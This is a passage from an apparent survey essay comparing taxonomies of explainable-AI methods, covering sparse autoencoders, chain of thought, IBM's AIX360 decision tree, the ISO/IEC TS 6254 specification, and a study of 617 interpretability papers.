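| Purpose | research, exploring and debugging models | responsibility, law, trust and ethics |
| Audience | developers and researchers | customers, patients and other lay users |
| Main time of use | training | when the model makes decisions |
| Desired quality | faithful and actionable | simple and easy to understand |

Biecek and Samek chose two cultures rather than five or ten because two are easy to remember. They accept that some applications fit neither culture and many have elements of both. The last row would be poor advice, since a rejected loan applicant needs a faithful explanation at least as much as a developer does.

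*A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) divides explainable AI by purpose and audience, and leaves aside the technical details of the methods. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) is also organized around people: who needs an explanation, what it should contain and how to present it. Its technical categories are coarse. It groups Integrated Gradients, LIME, counterfactuals and probing as "behavioral" methods, which explain how inputs influence outputs. Probing doesn't fit that description, because a probe reads activations.

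### Five methods under each proposal

The table classifies the same five methods under each scheme and shows whether each has one place, several or none. An asterisk means that the method isn't classified in the scheme, so its place was inferred from the scheme's definitions. The scheme in the first column is restricted to supervised models, which may strictly exclude the last three methods, but its axes can still be applied to them.

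| Method | Dib and Capus | Palikhe and colleagues | Schneider | Elisha and colleagues | Biecek and Samek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | One: local, specific, extrinsic* | Several: all three architectures* | Several: feature attribution, probing | One: pointwise, class-level | Several: RED and BLUE* |
| TCAV | One: global, specific, extrinsic | None | One: probing | None | Several: RED and BLUE* |
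| Sparse autoencoder | Several: local or global; specific, extrinsic* | One: decoder-only, mechanistic* | Several: mechanistic, probing* | None | One: RED* |
| Chain of thought | Several: local; intrinsic or extrinsic* | One: decoder-only | None of the four old headings; source is mainly the prompt | None | Several: RED and BLUE* |
| Natural Language Autoencoder | One: local, specific, extrinsic* | One: decoder-only, but no type fits* | One: probing* | None | One: RED* |

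A sparse autoencoder is both global and local because its list of features describes the model in general, while the features active on one prompt concern a single output. Dib and Capus use "intrinsic" only for models whose structure people can understand. That excludes large language models, so a chain of thought isn't intrinsic, even though the model produces it without any outside tool. Schneider puts Integrated Gradients in two categories because researchers also use it to find neurons that store facts, which he discusses under probing. He also puts GPT-4's written descriptions of neurons under probing, so a Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) probably belongs there too.

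No method has exactly one place in every column. The NLA comes closest, with a single place in four of the five, although it is the newest method and the least like the others. In the first column, it has the same three labels as Integrated Gradients. The labels are correct for both methods but describe them badly, because they don't show that Integrated Gradients is a formula that scores pixels or words, while the NLA is a trained model that can produce a made-up historical source.

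### How the proposals do on the tests

Overlap between categories is the least serious problem. Dib and Capus admit that their categories are not always exclusive, Biecek and Samek expect mixtures of theirs, and Schneider's criticism of the old headings amounts to the same admission. The architecture scheme divides models into fairly clear classes, but the same methods appear in several of them, so a reader has to look up feature attribution in three places. Elisha and colleagues have the most clearly separated axes.

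This limits their coverage, because they classify heatmaps, which four of the five methods don't produce. The old axes and the two cultures can classify almost any method, but mostly because they specify so little about it. Schneider's added dimensions cover new methods best, although it is hard to say whether an NLA counts as self-explanation, because its explainer starts as a copy of the model it explains.

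Some evidence suggests that two readers may classify the same method differently. Dib and Capus call attention mechanisms intrinsic explanations, while Palikhe and colleagues label attention-based methods post-hoc. Barbiero and colleagues count some concept-based approaches as model-agnostic, while Dib and Capus call TCAV, a concept-based method, model-specific, which is correct because it needs activations and gradients.

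The two architecture surveys, which share a lead author, are also inconsistent with each other. Of the 23 methods in both overview tables, two changed from local in June to global in September. One is ACDC, an algorithm that searches for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. The other switches off attention heads and records how the output changes. This is a small share, but the same team was applying one of the field's simplest distinctions. ACDC explains more than one output but less than the whole model, so neither label fits it well. The June table also had a column for access, which the September table dropped. That column listed two methods that rely on gradients as needing only external access.

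Purpose is also hard to agree on. Biecek and Samek list legal issues under BLUE, but *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), which builds a governance framework on their division, places compliance officers, auditors and documentation for legal review under RED. Biecek and Samek cite the original LIME paper as an influential example of RED, although its title contains the question "Why should I trust you?" and trust is one of the aims that give BLUE its name. These choices are defensible, since one document can serve both an auditor and a customer, but they show that a method's purpose depends on who is using it.

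Nearly all the proposals do badly on the last test, whether a category tells a user how its members fail. Elisha and colleagues give GradCAM, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients as examples of pointwise methods, but GradCAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomisation test and guided backpropagation failed it. The "decoder-only" category doesn't separate a heatmap with wrong scores from a chain of thought that omits a hint, and "RED" doesn't separate a sparse autoencoder from an NLA. The main exceptions are Schneider's static/dynamic distinction and his question about who explains, but he uses neither as a heading.

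### Minimal change or replacement?

One reason to keep the old names is that people already know them, as Schneider points out. Another is that new methods reuse old operations. Attribution patching uses gradients, for example, and replaying agent runs uses perturbation. Someone who recognises the operation can predict its weaknesses, such as giving a cause a score of zero when either of two causes would have been enough. New names could hide these connections, just as separate names hid the similarities that Zhang and colleagues' attribution grid shows.

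Categories based on current technology may also age faster than the old ones. Sorting by architecture, for example, made more sense when researchers studied BERT, T5 and GPT-2 side by side. On this view, the classic taxonomy can stay if it lets a method fall into several categories on each axis, as Speith's scheme does, and adds an axis when a new kind of method requires one. Researchers then don't have to relearn the older literature or translate its results.

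Supporters of replacement can answer that people only think they understand the old terms. If researchers disagree about whether attention is intrinsic, and one team changes its mind within months about what is local, familiarity is a reason for worry, because readers will look up a strange term but not "local". The old terms also date from a time when an explanation was a set of input scores from a fixed formula. An NLA doesn't fit any part of that description, and the labels "local, specific, extrinsic" don't show the difference.

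Adding axes to a taxonomy does not fix its confused categories as long as surveys keep them as headings, because most readers will remember the headings. Schneider's survey, for example, explains why the categories are confused and offers better questions, but still presents the methods under those categories. An auditor who looks up a method there first learns its category, such as probing, and may never reach the question of whether the explainer's answer could be fabricated.

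The case for minimal change is convincing for the names of operations, since "gradient" and "perturbation" still indicate something about how a method can go wrong. But there is also a convincing case for replacing stage, access and scope as the main headings, because they group methods that fail in very different ways. They remain useful facts about a method, and access determines whether someone can run it at all. None of the five schemes in the table is ready to replace them. The two that begin with the user help people state what they want to know, but don't help them tell which method will answer it correctly.

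## What a shared taxonomy is good for

Supporters of a common taxonomy expect it to help people choose an explanation method, write standards and build on earlier research. IBM has tried using one in a software toolkit to help people choose a method, and the international standards bodies have tried using one in a technical specification. A 2026 review of the field gives some idea of how well researchers currently build on earlier work.

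### Choosing a method with IBM's decision tree

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), an open-source toolkit with eight explanation methods and two evaluation metrics. The paper's taxonomy is a small decision tree. The user answers a question at each node until they reach a leaf, which lists the toolkit's methods of that kind or shows a question mark if the toolkit has none.

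Their example is a bank that uses a model to recommend loan decisions. The bank refused an applicant called Bob, who wants to know what he could change.

1. Does he want one fixed explanation (static) or one he can question further (interactive)? Static.
2. Does it concern the data or the model? The model.
3. Does it concern one prediction or the whole model? One prediction.
4. Does the model explain itself, or does a separate method explain it afterwards? The bank already has a model, so the explanation is post-hoc.
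5. Should it refer to features or to similar cases? Features, because Bob wants to know about his own profile.

The leaf contains the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which finds what was enough for the model to keep its decision and what had to be absent. For Bob, what had to be absent might be a higher income.

A loan officer who wants to check another applicant's approval gives the same answers as Bob until the last question, then chooses similar cases. A bank executive interested in the model's general behaviour answers question 3 differently from Bob and ends at a surrogate model. The tree separates Bob, the officer and the executive well because they want to see different things.

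The taxonomy is less helpful for choosing a method that will answer Bob correctly. Arya and colleagues put LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations in the same category as CEM, but SHAP and a plain gradient gave different scores in the film review example. These methods also answer different questions. Bob asked what would have changed the decision, which a counterfactual shows, while a feature score shows what counted against him.

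None of the tree's questions cover access to the model's internals either. Only the toolkit's software does, by separating "black-box" explainers from "white-box" ones, which generally need the internals. CEM is a white-box explainer, so if the bank rents its model from a company that provides only outputs, the tree leads Bob to a method the bank can't run.

### The same tree with a language model

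Now suppose the bank uses a language model that reads Bob's application letter and writes the refusal.

| Question | Ordinary loan model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Static or interactive? | static | either, since Bob could ask follow-up questions |
| Data or model? | model | model |
| One prediction or the whole model? | one prediction | one letter, written in hundreds of predictions |
| Post-hoc or self-explaining? | post-hoc | either |
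| Features or similar cases? | features | words, if post-hoc |

The interactive branch doesn't help, because the toolkit concentrates on static explanations. On the post-hoc branch, the toolkit requires text that has already been converted into vectors. CEM would then look for changes to those vectors, but a changed vector may not match any words Bob could have written.

The self-explaining branch looks more promising. Arya and colleagues included it for models that generate reasons in text, which was farsighted in 2019. But TED, the toolkit's method in this branch, trains a new model on past decisions and the explanations that loan officers wrote for them, so it wouldn't explain the language model the bank already uses. The branch also doesn't separate reasoning generated before the answer from a justification generated afterwards.

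Other recent methods fit worse. Sparse autoencoders would probably go with the methods that visualise a network's layers. An explanation of an agent's run has no place in the tree, because the "local" category covers only explanations of a single prediction.

None of the eight methods in the 2019 toolkit explains a model that writes text. Later releases may have added methods that do, so this criticism applies only to the tree and the original toolkit.

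Speith, whose proposal for a decision tree drew on this one, suggests making several trees, for different areas of application and for people outside computer science. He would also let the same question appear in more than one place, so that people with different purposes could reach the same method. The first question in a tree for language models could be whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) offers a separate scheme for the explanations that language models write when prompted. It covers their context, how the model generates and presents them, and how to evaluate them. This scheme would fill much of the gap in the self-explaining branch.

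### An international specification

Standards depend on agreed terms even more than toolkits do, because a supplier and an auditor who have never met must read them the same way. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a Technical Specification on explainability, TS 6254, on 5 September 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) present it as guidance for meeting legal requirements and call its taxonomy "non-exhaustive". INCITS, a US standards committee, has adopted it unchanged.

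The taxonomy has four groups of properties.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| What people need from the explanation | audience's expertise, activity it supports, scope, completeness, depth, reasoning path, implicit or explicit |
| Form | numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based, interactive tools |
| Technical approach | empirical analysis, post hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, architecture- and task-driven explainability |
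| Technical constraints | how general the method is, how much transparency it requires, how to display the result |

This taxonomy still divides post hoc methods into local and global, and the constraints in the last row resemble the older distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. But it treats scope, form and access as separate properties, so a method can be classified as both "visual" and "local", which some older surveys treated as alternatives.

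The specification seems to cover language models, but an auditor won't find them in the table of contents because no heading names language models, generative models or agents. The text under broader headings may still discuss them. The abbreviations in a draft from March 2025 include CEM and convolutional networks, but not large language models. The draft's definitions are broad enough to include them, since a system's "decision" can be a sentence or an image. Headings such as "multi-step processing" and "rationale generation as auxiliary output" could also cover a chain of thought and a justification.

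The definitions are probably more useful than the categories. For example, ISO/IEC separate two meanings of "black box". A program can obtain only the outputs of a closed box, and people can't understand an opaque box from its structure or content. A language model with published weights is opaque but not closed, while a small decision tree behind a paid service is closed but not opaque. An auditor who confuses the two might settle for LIME when the gradients are available.

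The March draft also distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected how the system made a decision. A justification gives information sufficient to make that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a model chooses option C because the prompt mentions that a professor favours it, and then lists medical facts that support C. Those facts may be a good justification, but a rationale would have to mention the professor.

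This is close to the distinction between faithful and merely plausible explanations, and a standard is a good place for it. However, the draft counts both as explanations, so a supplier could meet a contractual demand for "an explanation" with a text that omits the real cause. Contract writers should ask for a rationale and say how the supplier must test it.

The ISO/IEC draft defines behaviour broadly enough to include a relationship among several decisions, such as the steps an agent took in a failed booking. But it keeps the usual meanings of "local" and "global", so neither term fits an explanation of a single run.

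*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites the view that explainability standards make it possible to create quality models for certification and auditing. That is plausible, because certifiers need fixed terms. But the terms don't define what counts as passing, since two methods with the same labels can need entirely different tests.

Calls for a standard also tend to produce more taxonomies. In *The Need for Standardised Explainability*, Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) blamed the failure of existing methods to meet industry's needs in part on a lack of standardisation, then proposed their own definitions and a tentative taxonomy. An organisation whose members are national standards bodies has a better chance of ending this proliferation, if people use its terms.

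### What 617 papers show about accumulation

Research accumulates when people can tell which earlier results apply to a new method. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explainability research accumulates poorly. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes/no questions about what each of 617 papers claims. The papers come from three major machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024, though the detailed results also include ICLR 2025.

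By this count, 77% of the papers propose a new method, while only 11% formally define explainability or interpretability. Experiments on faithfulness are much more common than user studies (56% versus 11%).

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. The table compares the topics of the papers with the methods the respondents used in a recent project. Categories can overlap in both columns.

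| Category | Papers | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, including sparse autoencoders | 31% | 29.4% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 11.8% |
| Feature attribution | 18% | 70.6% |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | 26.5% |
| Explanations based on language models | – | 23.5% |

Feature attribution is the main topic of fewer than a fifth of the papers, but most respondents used it. Mechanistic interpretability seems to be growing. Its share of papers rose at all three conferences between the two editions, for example from 8% to 17% at ICML. Feature attribution's share fell at NeurIPS and hardly changed at the other two. A taxonomy centred on gradients and perturbation still suits much of what people use, but it covers less of what researchers now publish.

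The gaps in the table come from the categories. The survey included counterfactuals and explanations written by language models, but the questions about the papers included neither, so a paper on chains of thought might not count towards any topic.

Sparse autoencoders cause the opposite problem, because a paper on them can count as both concept-based and mechanistic, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many do. Depending on the overlap, the two categories together could make up 31% to 50% of the papers. A shared taxonomy that recorded the unit and the operation separately would make the overlap easy to count.

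The figures are also uncertain because the researchers checked only 25 of the roughly 12,000 answers by hand, about one per question. They agreed with 22 of the 25 (88%), but with so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The low percentages are the least reliable. If Gemini wrongly found a formal definition in 12% of the papers, the reported figure would be 12% even if no paper contained one. The finding that most papers propose new methods is more reliable, since errors at that rate wouldn't reverse it.

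The survey is so small that each person accounts for about three percentage points, and 70.6% of respondents work in academia, so it is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Still, the 24 people who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Of all respondents, 52.9% chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it.

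Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of this variety may reflect different tasks. But "feature attribution" is too broad a label for researchers to build on each other's findings. One team may find that its heatmaps miss an important word, and another that its heatmaps catch it, only because the first used plain gradients and the second used Integrated Gradients. To compare such results, a reader needs to know at least the operation, the baseline and what the scores are supposed to explain.

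### Would shared categories help?

One objection is that different users need different taxonomies. Speith recommends different kinds of scheme to different readers, and thinks the mixed schemes suit newcomers despite his warnings about them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues match explanation strategies to the roles of the people involved. The ISO/IEC specification gives separate objectives for developers, auditors, regulators, people affected by a decision and several other groups. The same short list of methods would serve Bob and the bank executive badly.

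This is a good argument against having one tree for everyone, but it doesn't rule out shared terms. Speith's database would let Bob's adviser search for methods that suggest changes to an application, and let an auditor search for methods that need only outputs. Both would still have to mean the same thing by "local" or "post-hoc", particularly if the auditor later reviews the explanation that Bob received. Speith also points out that a taxonomy with no methods sorted into it has yet to show any practical use.

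The more serious objection comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who argue that the main problems are unclear definitions, poor evaluation and explanations that don't lead to action. Their survey gives this some support: 15 of the 34 respondents didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, while 8 didn't know which method to choose. A taxonomy mostly helps with choosing a method. Someone who has chosen LIME must still pick settings that can change its scores a great deal.

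Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability has no clear measure of progress, whereas deep learning had the accuracy of its predictions. This is their answer to the possible objection that definitions will emerge as methods improve, just as theory came after practice in deep learning. For example, a new heatmap method can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Nobody has shown which result matters for a given use, and a neater taxonomy wouldn't settle that question.

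But definitions and categories overlap. The distinction between rationale and justification sorts explanations and also determines how to test them. A rationale requires evidence that the stated cause affected the decision, while a justification requires only that the stated reasons support it. Shared categories are most useful when they affect testing in this way. Agreeing on whether a sparse autoencoder is "concept-based" or "mechanistic" would help people count papers, but it wouldn't help them check whether a feature has been interpreted correctly.

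None of these works measured whether a taxonomy leads to better choices. Arya and colleagues described how people might use their tree, ISO/IEC issued guidance, and Moshkovitz and colleagues counted papers and asked about difficulties. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give practitioners a classifier with a planted fault, such as the horse classifier's watermark, and count how many pick a method that reveals it. One group would use a decision tree, another a plain list of methods with their known weaknesses, and a third whatever they normally use. The list might well prove as effective as the tree.
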